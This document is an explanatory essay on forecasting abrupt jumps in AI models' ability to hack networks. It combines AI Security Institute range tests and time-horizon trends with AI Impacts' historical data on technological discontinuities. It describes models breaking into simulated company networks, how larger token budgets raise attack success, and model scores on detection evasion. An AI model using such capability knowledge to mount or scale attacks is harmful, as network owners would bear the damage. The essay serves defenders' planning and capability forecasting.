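# Forecasting Sudden Jumps in AI Hacking Ability from the History of Technology

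## AI hacking and the question of sudden jumps

AI models can now carry out parts of a cyberattack without human help, and some can carry out whole attacks in test environments. Governments and companies that defend computer networks want to know what the next models will be able to do before those models exist. The usual way to estimate this is to give each new model the same set of tasks, plot the scores against time and extend the line. This works as long as ability grows at a fairly steady rate. If ability on an attack task jumps between one model release and the next, defenders lose months of preparation time that they had expected to have based on the forecast.

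A test from late 2026 shows the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest so far, and then had three OpenAI models try to break into it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, released only that July, never succeeded, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning titled *A major step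 change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The counts give only a rough comparison between the models, even though going from never succeeding to always succeeding looks like a clear jump. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have got in with more time, more text to work with or different prompting. Counting only complete break-ins also treats an attempt that gets most of the way as a failure. The test was also easier than a real attack in some respects. A setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, no security team was watching the network, and AISI had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

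Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, give a rough measure of how many months are at stake. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An attack ability that first appears in a closed model, behind its developer's safeguards, may therefore be available to anyone about half a year later. If it appears in the closed model several months early and the gap stays the same, it will reach open-weight models early too.

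### The tasks and how testers measure them

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, such as a program accepting more text than it has memory to hold. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a vulnerability, such as an input that crashes that program or makes it run the attacker's code. Vulnerability discovery means finding the weakness, for instance by reading the code and noticing that it doesn't check the text's length. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working exploit. An attacker needs both, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and a model that is good at one isn't necessarily as good at the other.

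The simplest common test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a self-contained hacking puzzle. A typical one might be a small website with a single deliberate flaw that exposes a secret string of characters. The model proves it exploited the flaw by producing the string.

A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it. The study followed seven models over eighteen months. With a fixed limit on text, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

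Results depend a good deal on the token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are fragments of text roughly the length of a short word. On The Last Ones and a second range, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the person running the model. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools. For example, a scaffold might send the model's command to a computer and return the output.

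AISI uses a simple scaffold and a budget of only 2.5 million tokens for its shorter tasks, as it explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The low cap understates what models can do, but it lets AISI compare models from different dates on equal terms. Without such limits, it is easy to mistake the effect of more computing for an improvement in the model.

### What a trend line can and cannot predict

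Extrapolating a trend means measuring how fast something has been changing and assuming it will keep changing at that pace. AISI does this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. This means AISI expects the model to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite.

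AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date. On such a curve the horizon doubles at regular intervals, so that a horizon of $h_0$ grows in $t$ months to

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d},$$

where $d$ is the doubling time. Take a horizon of 16 minutes and a doubling time of eight months. The curve reaches 32 minutes after eight months and 64 minutes after sixteen. A defender who worries about attacks that take an expert 64 minutes would therefore plan on having sixteen months to prepare.

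Now suppose the next model comes out a month later and already has a horizon of 64 minutes. The trend had implied a wait of sixteen months, so that level has arrived fifteen months early. More careful curve-fitting would not have helped, because the earlier points contain information about the average pace but very little about whether a future model will break from it. A forecast made after the jump is also uncertain. One point cannot show whether the old pace will resume from the new level, a faster pace has begun, or the next few models will barely improve while the old curve catches up. AISI itself warns that the curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

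### Fast, accelerating and discontinuous progress

People arguing about AI hacking often fail to distinguish between the claims that progress is fast, that it is speeding up, and that it has jumped. The evidence can be good for one of these claims and poor for another.

Whether progress is fast depends only on its pace. A horizon that doubles every few months is growing fast, even though it can do so for years without a surprise. AISI's evidence of fast progress is strong, since the direction and rapid growth held up across the models, methods and outside data it examined.

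Progress can accelerate without a sudden jump, because the pace can rise without any one model standing far above the trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. In the example above, the shorter doubling time means reaching 64 minutes in a little over nine months instead of sixteen. Epoch AI, which keeps a general index of AI ability that combines many benchmarks, finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year.

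A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance that puts a result well above the past trend, however steep that trend was. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both of AISI's doubling trends. AISI could not yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Acceleration and jumps require different tests. To look for acceleration, Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data, some straight and some bending upwards, and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of ability it checked. To look for a jump, an analyst compares one new result with the earlier trend, so the test depends heavily on having the right trend. Suppose the true doubling time has fallen to 4.7 months and the analyst is still using eight. A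 model that reaches 64 minutes after 9.4 months is exactly on schedule, but the analyst will record it as more than six months early. At least some apparent jumps are probably accelerations that nobody had yet noticed.

Defenders need a short timetable if AI progress is fast but steady, and they need to keep shortening it if progress accelerates. A jump is worse because a timetable based on the trend won't account for it, so their only protection is slack they built in beforehand.

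### One task or general ability

It also matters whether a jump is in general ability or specific to one task. A jump in general ability would improve a model's performance on many unrelated kinds of work at about the same time, such as mathematics, writing and hacking. A task-specific jump shows up in one kind of work, or even in one part of hacking, while other parts improve at their old pace or not at all.

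The security company Irregular tested two of the models that AISI had tested on Zero Energy, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports uneven gains. In one suite of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. On a set of long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On short tasks in evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, the two models scored 51% and 52%. Those scores leave plenty of room for improvement, so a ceiling on the test does not explain the lack of change. Zero Energy, where the same two models' results were as far apart as possible, had no security team to evade.

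The difference can also show up between kinds of test or skill. AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found "continued improvement" on CTF tasks and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the same model and judged the advance in exploit development to be clearly large, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget.

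Much of the debate about sudden progress in AI concerns general ability, particularly whether machines will reach the human level abruptly. The narrower question here is whether AI's ability at specific attack tasks will jump. A sudden improvement in exploit development can catch a defender unprepared even if everything else about the model is on trend.

### Why forecasters turn to older technologies

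There is far too little data on AI hacking ability to tell, by counting past jumps, whether they come once a year or once every twenty years. AISI's fitted trend begins in late 2024 and rests on a small number of models, and its longest horizons depend on six tasks of eight hours or more. The data are enough, though, for a tolerable estimate of the pace. Before Mythos Preview, leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

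Analysts therefore take a base rate from other technologies, meaning how often something happens in a class of comparable cases. An insurer with no record of a new driver similarly starts from the accident rate of other drivers. Records for bridges, ships and explosives go back generations, long enough to include both sudden jumps and periods without them.

The main collection of such records comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. The group began its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) to learn whether AI might advance abruptly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the main results, including ten events that each clearly advanced some measure of technology by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate.

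These records include examples of fast, accelerating and discontinuous progress, which are easier to tell apart there than in two years of benchmark scores. The best chess programs improved so steadily that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. Book production in Western Europe grew faster after the printing press arrived, with its doubling time falling from 104 years to 43, but the records show no clear jump at that moment. The speed of transatlantic travel did jump in 1919, when two pilots flew across nonstop at about four times the record speed of passenger liners, which had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years.

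AI Impacts intended the frequency of such leaps as a starting estimate, to be adjusted using evidence about AI itself. How well it applies to hacking is debatable. A flight across an ocean and a score on a cyber range seem to have little in common, and the jumps also differ in size. AI Impacts excluded jumps of less than ten years ahead of trend, while the disputes about AI hacking concern differences of months.

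## What a technological discontinuity is and how its size is measured

AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years earlier the advance came than the past trend predicted, so that its researchers can compare ships with bridges and explosives. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group arrived at its figures, as of December 2019. Some of the steps are arithmetic, but the most important ones depend on a researcher's judgment.

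### Collecting the records

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of inventions or trends that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs that looked abrupt. Because they were looking for jumps, jumps are probably more common in their collection than in technology in general.

Measuring the size of a suggested discontinuity requires choosing a quantity to track. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, that could be the pounds of cotton one worker gins in a day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth, or the number of workers injured. The researchers preferred quantities for which they could find data, and they avoided ones that would jump for an uninteresting reason. For instance, if explosive power per gram jumps, then explosive power per gram divided by the number of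 people needed to set off the bomb will probably jump too, and counting both adds no information.

For each quantity, they then collected the best performance known at each date, recording only what they were confident of. If the best machine of 1909 reached somewhere between 10 and 12 units, they entered 10. If they knew only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015. Both practices make the jump at that entry look smaller, but they can make the next jump look bigger because it is measured from a base that is too low or too late.

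The researchers score a record only if there are at least two earlier ones, because they can't calculate a rate of progress from just one. They also leave out records whose value is too ambiguous and records from periods where they suspect earlier data is missing.

### The formula

Suppose a quantity stood at $x_{\text{last}}$ in year $t_{\text{last}}$, and a new record takes it to $x_{\text{new}}$ in year $t_{\text{new}}$. If it had been growing along a straight line at $r$ units a year, the size of the discontinuity is

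$$D = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}}).$$

The fraction is the number of years the old trend would have needed to make the new progress. Subtracting the years that actually passed gives how many years early the record came.

In AI Impacts' example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development raises it to 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so $D$ is 95 years.

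Many technologies grow by a roughly constant percentage each year instead of a constant amount. The same calculation then works on logarithms:

$$D = \frac{\ln x_{\text{new}} - \ln x_{\text{last}}}{g} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}}),$$

where $g$ is the average yearly increase in $\ln x$. To see the difference this makes, suppose the quantity in the example had risen from 500 to 600 over the fifty years before the last record. On a straight line that is 2 units a year, and the jump to 800 is 95 years as before. On an exponential curve it is growth of about 0.37% a year, and the same jump comes to 74 years.

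Above its ten-year minimum, AI Impacts calls jumps of up to a hundred years moderate and bigger ones large.

A discontinuity's score in years depends on the earlier pace of progress as much as on the size of the leap. The first nuclear weapons were over two thousand times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives, and AI Impacts puts them about 7,000 years ahead of trend. An Egyptian pyramid less than five times as tall as anything before it scores about 9,000 years, because heights had been rising so slowly.

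When the trend is fast, by contrast, even a large jump equals only a short period of progress. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for the cyber time horizon, a sudden sixfold leap would put a model only about twelve months ahead of trend. To reach the ten-year threshold, a model would have to beat the trend by a factor of almost fifty million. A forecaster using AI Impacts' records for hacking therefore can't apply the same thresholds unchanged.

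### Choosing the past rate

Everything in the formula except the past rate comes straight from the records. The researchers reconsider that rate at each new record, because the best guess about a trend changes with more history.

Researchers at AI Impacts first decide on the shape of the past trend. They assume a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly follow something else, and they don't tend to search for curves that fit better. This restraint seems sensible, because someone with enough curves to choose from can make almost any jump look like part of the trend. The researchers usually treat a trend that doesn't bend upwards as a straight line, and in doubtful cases they lean towards an exponential.

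That lean towards exponentials makes jumps look smaller when a quantity is growing, because an exponential through two points climbs faster beyond them than a straight line does. It makes jumps look bigger when a quantity is falling. Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, applied both versions of the formula to the time it takes to travel around the world. The record that an aeroplane set in 1931 was 11 years early on the straight-line version and 40.5 years early on the logarithmic version. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year early on the straight-line version and 27.5 years early on the logarithmic one, so whether the first human spaceflight passes the ten-year threshold depends on the choice of curve. The logarithmic version is easier to defend here, since the straight line would eventually have predicted negative travel times.

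The researchers also have to decide how far back the trend goes. If a quantity was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they may measure a record from 1992 against the rate since 1967 and ignore the flat years. This choice changed the results for land speed records, whose growth went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year just after the first jet-propelled vehicle. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when it compared each record with the average pace since the beginning, but it found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when it split the same records into several straight-line periods.

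The rate is the difference between the first and last records in the chosen period, divided by the years between them. Statisticians would more often fit a line through all the points, but AI Impacts considers the simple average good enough because a researcher has already checked that the period follows a steady trend. However, the rate then depends entirely on two records, and the first is often the oldest and least reliable. In the example above, if the quantity had started at 550 instead of 500, the past rate would be 1 unit a year and the discontinuity would be 195 years instead of 95.

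One record far above the trend isn't enough to tell whether progress has sped up, so the researchers wait for two in a row before they switch to a faster rate, and they start the new trend at the third point. When progress really has sped up, the second record therefore usually counts as another jump, even though it is part of the same change.

The formula also doesn't count progress that only catches up after a stall. Suppose the quantity in the example had stayed at 600 for a hundred years and then jumped to 800. The jump still equals 100 years of progress, but 100 years have passed, so $D$ is zero. In one sense this is right, because the quantity reached 800 exactly when it would have on the old trend. But the jump would still have surprised anyone who had watched the quantity stay flat for a century, and a defender who had relaxed during the stall would have been just as unprepared as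 if the trend had broken.

### Which jumps count as robust

A record can be far from a trend line just because the line was a poor guess. The researchers therefore call a discontinuity robust if one of them, Grace, judges it a clear departure from a well-established trend. The vaguer the trend, the further above it a record must be to qualify. Grace did not call the discontinuities robust for 48 of the 63 events that caused jumps.

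A large measured discontinuity may be the result of missing or noisy data. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend in pounds ginned per person per day, but so little information survives about early gins that AI Impacts thinks missing records could easily account for both. The data on book production are somewhat noisy and mostly come at intervals of a hundred years, so Grace did not find it very surprising that a point was sometimes a century ahead of the best guess.

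No formula determines the label, although a statistical model of past forecast errors could serve some of the same purpose. Another researcher might well apply the label to different cases. Ten events had robust jumps of over a century of progress. Grace expected many small errors in the data, but would have been surprised if fixing them had added or removed more than three events from that list.

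### The Great Eastern

The SS Great Eastern, a British passenger ship launched in 1858, is a good test of the method because its score changes so much with the assumed trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts it 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity that shipbuilders calculated from a ship's length and width, and 407 years ahead in displacement, the ship's weight.

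The researchers had no long series for ships in general, so they compared it with the largest warships of the Royal Navy. These are a reasonable substitute, because the largest ship in the world in 1855, the liner Persia, was only slightly bigger than the largest warship. The record for all ships could never be below the navy's, so it can't have climbed much more steeply than the navy's and still been almost level with it in 1855.

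The navy's largest ship had 1,522 tons in 1637 and 3,853 tons in 1855, which is average growth of about 0.43% a year. The Great Eastern, three years later, had 22,990. The logarithmic formula gives

$$D = \frac{\ln 22{,}990 - \ln 3{,}853}{0.00426} - 3 \approx 416 \text{ years}.$$

Other assumptions about the same navy records give very different results:

| Assumed past trend in tonnage | Years ahead of trend |
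|---|---|
| Straight line since 1637 | about 1,790 |
| Exponential since 1637 | 416 |
| Exponential since 1832 | about 110 |
| Hyperbola | 11 |

The third row is there because the navy's ships had begun to grow faster. The consecutive records of 1839 and 1852 were each 41 years early. Under AI Impacts' rule about two surprises in a row, a researcher could have started a new trend there, with growth of about 1.6% a year. The Great Eastern would then have been just over one century ahead of the trend instead of four.

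The hyperbola is a curve that bends upwards more and more sharply until it becomes vertical. AI Impacts noticed that one divided by the cube of the tonnage fell along a fairly straight line, which means that tonnage $T$ in year $y$ followed

$$T = \left(\frac{1}{c\,y + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

for some constants $c$ and $d$. When the expression under the fraction line reaches zero, the tonnage becomes infinite, and the navy's records put that moment at about 1869. On this curve the navy's own ships produced no jumps of more than ten years, where the usual method finds eleven.

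The curve is not arbitrary, since it fits two centuries of records, but the score of 11 years is misleading. If the trend allows ships of any size by 1869, a ship launched in 1858 can be at most about 11 years early. An infinitely large ship would have scored the same as the Great Eastern. For displacement, the corresponding figure is 13 years.

The hyperbola was also a bad forecast. It predicted infinitely large ships by 1869, but the navy's record in 1876 was still under 9,000 tons. The Great Eastern remained the longest ship ever built until 1899. The exponential trends are therefore the more believable comparison, and the ship was over a century ahead of both. The size of the discontinuity can't be estimated much more precisely than that, so "400 years" is probably best read as "at least a hundred".

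Sempere also studied the Great Eastern and called it a discontinuity of about 40 years, because 41 years passed before another ship exceeded its length. This uses the same term for a different measurement, the time the rest of the world took to catch up, which nobody could have known in 1858. A forecaster judging a new AI model in the week of its release can only compare it with the past trend.

### The Pyramid of Djoser

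According to Grace, the world's tallest structures took about seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres. Then, in about 2650 BC, the Egyptians built the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser. Over about the next century, four more pyramids broke the record, the last of them reaching 146.5 metres.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Pyramid of Djoser about 9,000 years ahead of trend. The Meidum Pyramid, built forty years later and almost 50% taller, was about 1,000 years ahead. The Bent Pyramid, the next record holder, was only about 12 years ahead.

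These scores fall so quickly because of how the past rate is calculated. When Meidum was built, the average pace already included Djoser, but it spread that leap over thousands of years of tiny mounds and towers, so Meidum still looked extraordinary. By the time of the Bent Pyramid, there had been two large jumps in a row, so it was compared with the pace of the pyramids themselves. AI Impacts left out the Bent Pyramid, whose 12 years are doubtful anyway because sources date it to either 2605 or about 2600 BC, and the later date would put it below the ten-year threshold.

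Grace judged the discontinuity at Djoser robust but not the one at Meidum, because it was unclear what trend to expect after a leap like Djoser. In Grace's view, the more basic event was a change in the growth rate, and Djoser was just the start of it. The formula can't show such a change because it scores each record separately. Someone who had seen only the first pyramid couldn't have told whether it was a single extraordinary building or the start of a building boom. AISI was in much the same position with the two models of spring 2026.

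Anyone who expected the faster pace to last would also have been wrong. The tallest pyramid kept the height record for almost four thousand years, and Lincoln Cathedral finally passed it in 1311.

### Definitions from the study of industries

Business scholars wrote about technological discontinuities decades before AI Impacts did, but usually without a formula for measuring their size. Ehrnberg (1995), in *On the definition and measurement of technological discontinuities*, reviewed this literature and found great confusion about what changes abruptly. Most researchers who treated technological change as a change in the skills firms need did not report how they measured its size.

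The best-known definition of a technological discontinuity comes from a 1986 article by Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson. Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, quote it as an advance so great that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design can make older technologies competitive". The advance can be a new kind of product or a new way of making an old one. Tushman and Anderson also distinguished changes that build on established firms' skills from changes that make those skills useless. They tested their ideas on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, they expected changes that make existing skills useless to bring more new firms into an industry, and the evidence supported this.

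This definition compares a new technology with the one it replaces, not with the past trend, so it can include changes that AI Impacts would leave out. For example, optical fibre replaced copper in transatlantic cables after 1980. Tushman and Anderson would probably have counted this change, because no copper cable could compete with fibre, however well engineers designed it. But AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in total transatlantic bandwidth between 1956 and 2018. Fibre may simply have kept the old trend going.

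Conversely, the Great Eastern has one of the largest scores in AI Impacts' collection but probably would not qualify under Tushman and Anderson's definition, because smaller ships competed with it successfully. It ran at a loss for years, and its owners never filled its holds.

An advance in AI hacking could meet either definition without meeting the other. A model exactly on AISI's trend could still make older ways of finding vulnerabilities uncompetitive, for example by being cheap enough to run on every program a company uses. Defenders would then have to change how they work, even though forecasts based on the trend had been right. A model well ahead of the trend might change little in practice if it cost too much to run.

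In a later study, *Technological discontinuities and dominant designs* (1990), Anderson and Tushman followed the cement, glass and minicomputer industries over periods of up to 92 years. After a discontinuity, rival designs usually competed until one became the standard, and most of the technical progress came during those periods of competition. The design that started the discontinuity never became the standard. Like the example of the pyramids, this suggests that the size of the first jump can be a poor guide to how much progress will follow.

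### Steps and plateaus

In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that technologies tended to improve in steps rather than smoothly, with plateaus between the steps where performance barely changed. If technology normally develops this way, sudden improvements are common and a smooth curve is mostly a convenient simplification.

With two colleagues, they later turned the idea into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which allows both the size of the steps and the time between them to vary (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*). They tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, using a combined 804 years of data. It predicted performance better than traditional smooth curves, including the exponential behind Moore's law, the rule that the density of computer chips doubles at regular intervals. They also found that this exponential pattern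 did not hold for every technology, even within a single market.

AI Impacts would not count most of these steps as discontinuities, because its formula picks out only steps that are larger than the average rate of progress would predict for the wait before them. If a technology stays the same for ten years, gains 20 units at once, and then repeats this pattern, its average rate is 2 units a year. Each step is worth ten years of progress and follows a ten-year wait, so it scores zero. A technology could therefore improve entirely by sudden steps for a century without appearing in AI Impacts' records.

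AI models fit this pattern because developers publish them as separate releases, and the best score on any test stays flat in between. A higher score on release day is therefore no evidence of a discontinuity until someone compares the gain with the length of the wait. Sood and colleagues found that technologies with long average waits continued to improve in large steps, so a defender could have good reason to prepare for a large step after a long quiet period, even if AI Impacts would score that step at zero.

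## How often discontinuities have happened

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress. (Grace's summary gives 37 trends in one place and 38 in others, but its percentages are based on 38.) One event can cause jumps in several trends. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser counts three times because the group kept separate lists for all structures, for freestanding ones, and for freestanding ones that still existed at the time.

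Grace judged 20 of the 88 jumps robust, and 14 of those were also longer than a century. Ten events caused those 14 jumps. If an event appears in more than one trend, the table lists only one of them.

| Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 9,000 | 4.8 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 32 |
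| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship tonnage | 416 | 6.0 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 78 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | 2.5 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers | 351 | 4.1 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | 132 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 | over 2,000 |
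| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 | 35 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 | 2.7 |

These jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The trends cover 21 subjects, and nine of those, or 43%, had such a jump. Only two trends had more than one, and both concern speed across the Atlantic.

Grace also compared the number of large robust jumps with the years covered, the number of new data points and the total progress made:

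| Measure | All trends | Trends with at least one such jump |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps per trend per year | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Share of new data points that were jumps | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of total progress that came from jumps | 14% | 38% |

The yearly figure is an average of the rates in the individual trends, so a 70-year trend counts as much as a 12,000-year one. Dividing the total number of discontinuities by the total number of years across all trends gives only about 0.02% a year. AI Impacts warns that this lower figure depends heavily on how often one counts thousands of early years with poor data.

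Grace had expected jumps to be rarer, but changed that view partly because the researchers kept finding them where they weren't particularly looking. Most date from after 1800, though this may only reflect better records. The rate hasn't obviously risen since then. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps, seven had happened by 1960.

### Why the figures are upper bounds

People suggested trends to AI Impacts because they thought the trends had jumped, which can make large jumps look much more common than they are. Suppose technology had 1,000 measurable trends and 20 of them, or 2%, contained a large jump. If people suggested half of those 20 and 2% of the others, the researchers would receive about 30 suggestions and find a large jump in a third of them.

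AI Impacts therefore calls its results a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound isn't strict, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. But the bias towards jumpy trends probably has a much larger effect than the missed jumps, and it affects all the percentages in the table, since they come from the same trends.

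The frequency of jumps also varies greatly with the kind of metric. Sixteen of the trends track what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of ships, which are good to have but aren't the product's main purpose. These trends contain 73 of the 88 jumps. Six other trends track how well a product does its main job, and they contain two jumps, neither larger than a century of progress.

It isn't obvious which category hacking belongs in. For a company building a general-purpose model, writing exploits is one feature among many, which would suggest a high rate of jumps. But if the company trains the model specifically for security work, writing exploits is closer to the model's main purpose.

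### A survey that did not start from jumps

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. Sempere read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the discontinuities seemed big, which is 24% of the technologies. Sempere guessed that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large robust jump, which would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

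This sample is fairer, but the measurement is much rougher. Sempere didn't calculate how many years ahead of trend each technology was, and acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them.

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group's 32% is a share of strong candidates, since the group had already screened out unpromising technologies. Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would become strong candidates. If so, the chance for a randomly chosen technology is 24% of 32%, or about 8%, which agrees with Sempere's guess. Of the eight technologies in both investigations, Sempere had rated seven as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three. Using three-sevenths instead of 32% raises the estimate to 10%, but seven cases are far too few to show which estimate is more accurate.

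The same researcher noted that some entries on the list are as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms. A broad field has more places where a jump could happen, so the rate for one specific technology should be lower. But when Sempere sorted the list by breadth, he found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries.

Other readers doubted some of the 12 cases. Petroleum use may have shot up, for instance, without any jump in people's ability to heat their homes. Sempere also counted the MOSFET, the type of transistor in modern chips, but when it arrived in 1959, the number of computations a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same pace. These objections suggest that 24% is too high for jumps in things people were trying to improve.

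Sempere's yearly rate depends on the starting date used for each technology. The average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years from the technology's first mention, or about 0.1% a year. Sempere thought this misleading, because people had thought about flying for millennia before they could do much about it. The average fell to 88 years, or about 1% a year, when Sempere left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that came later. For AI, Sempere used forecasting experience rather than a calculation to raise the chance of a large robust jump to around 30%, with a rate of perhaps 2% a year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps.

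### Per year, per model or per unit of progress

A forecaster who wants the chance of a jump in AI hacking next year has to choose one of AI Impacts' rates, and the choice matters more than anything in the underlying records. The yearly rate gives 0.1%. Now suppose that six models a year set a new record on some attack task. If each has a 1.4% chance of being a jump, the chance of at least one in a year is

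$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^6 \approx 8\%.$$

This is about eighty times as high. If hacking is one of the jumpier trends, with a rate of 4.9% per data point, the result is 26%.

Six records a year is a reasonable assumption for general ability, since four models set records on Epoch AI's index in the seven months from September 2024 to April 2025. For the older technologies, dividing the 1.4% rate per data point by the 0.1% yearly rate suggests that a typical trend had a new data point about every fourteen years. So in most of the years behind the 0.1% figure, nobody set a record and no jump could have happened, which is a good reason not to use the yearly rate for AI.

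The rate per data point has a different fault. If a company releases two modest upgrades instead of one big one, the number of records doubles but the technology improves no faster, and each record is less likely to be a jump. A forecaster using 1.4% per model would still double the estimated risk. Because AI companies release models often, 8% may be too high for jumps as extreme as those in the table.

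The frequency of jumps is probably best measured against total progress, which doesn't depend on the release schedule. Grace found that large robust jumps accounted for 16% of progress on a logarithmic scale, the right scale for a quantity that keeps doubling. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the cyber time horizon doubles about 2.6 times a year. If jumps accounted for 16% of that growth, they would contribute about 0.4 doublings a year, enough for one fourfold jump every five years. This estimate assumes that jumps in AI would be fourfold. It is also affected by the bias towards jumpy trends, so once every five years is better read as a ceiling than as a forecast.

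These rates apply to a single trend. A defender who tracks twenty attack tasks has many more chances to see a jump in at least one of them, although one new model may cause several jumps at once.

### What "ten years ahead" means in a fast trend

These calculations treat a jump in AI as the same sort of event as a jump in bridge spans, but on AISI's cyber trend the ten-year threshold means about 25 doublings at once, or a nearly 50 million-fold increase. A model with a time horizon of 16 minutes would have to jump to tasks that take an expert almost 1,500 years of non-stop work. Test scores have even less room for such a jump, because a success rate of 10% can double only three times before it gets close to the maximum.

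No plausible result in AI hacking could count as a ten-year jump, so the absence of such jumps isn't evidence that progress is smooth. Forecasters need a measure of jump size that works at any rate of progress.

One way to compare these jumps with AI progress is to count doublings. The George Washington Bridge had 1.9 times the span of the previous record holder, just under one doubling. The median jump among the ten events was about 2.4 doublings, which AISI's trend covers in 11 months. Half of the most extreme jumps in AI Impacts' collection would therefore put a cyber model less than a year ahead of trend. By this measure, the leads of a few months that people argue over are comparable to some large historical jumps.

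A doubling is much harder to achieve in some fields than in others. Bridge builders had taken a century to increase the span from 577 feet to 1,850, which is less than two doublings, so nearly doubling it again in one step was remarkable. By contrast, a quantity that doubles several times a year may well jump by one doubling because of luck or a slightly late release.

Another option is to divide the lead by the length of the earlier trend. In all ten cases the lead was longer than the period over which AI Impacts had measured the past rate. The George Washington Bridge had the lowest ratio, with a lead of 132 years and an earlier trend of 103 years. AISI's fitted trend was about 18 months long in spring 2026, so a comparable model would have had to be more than 18 months ahead, a leap of about fourteenfold. A model seven months ahead would fall well short, even though its leap of 1.5 doublings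 would be bigger than the bridge's.

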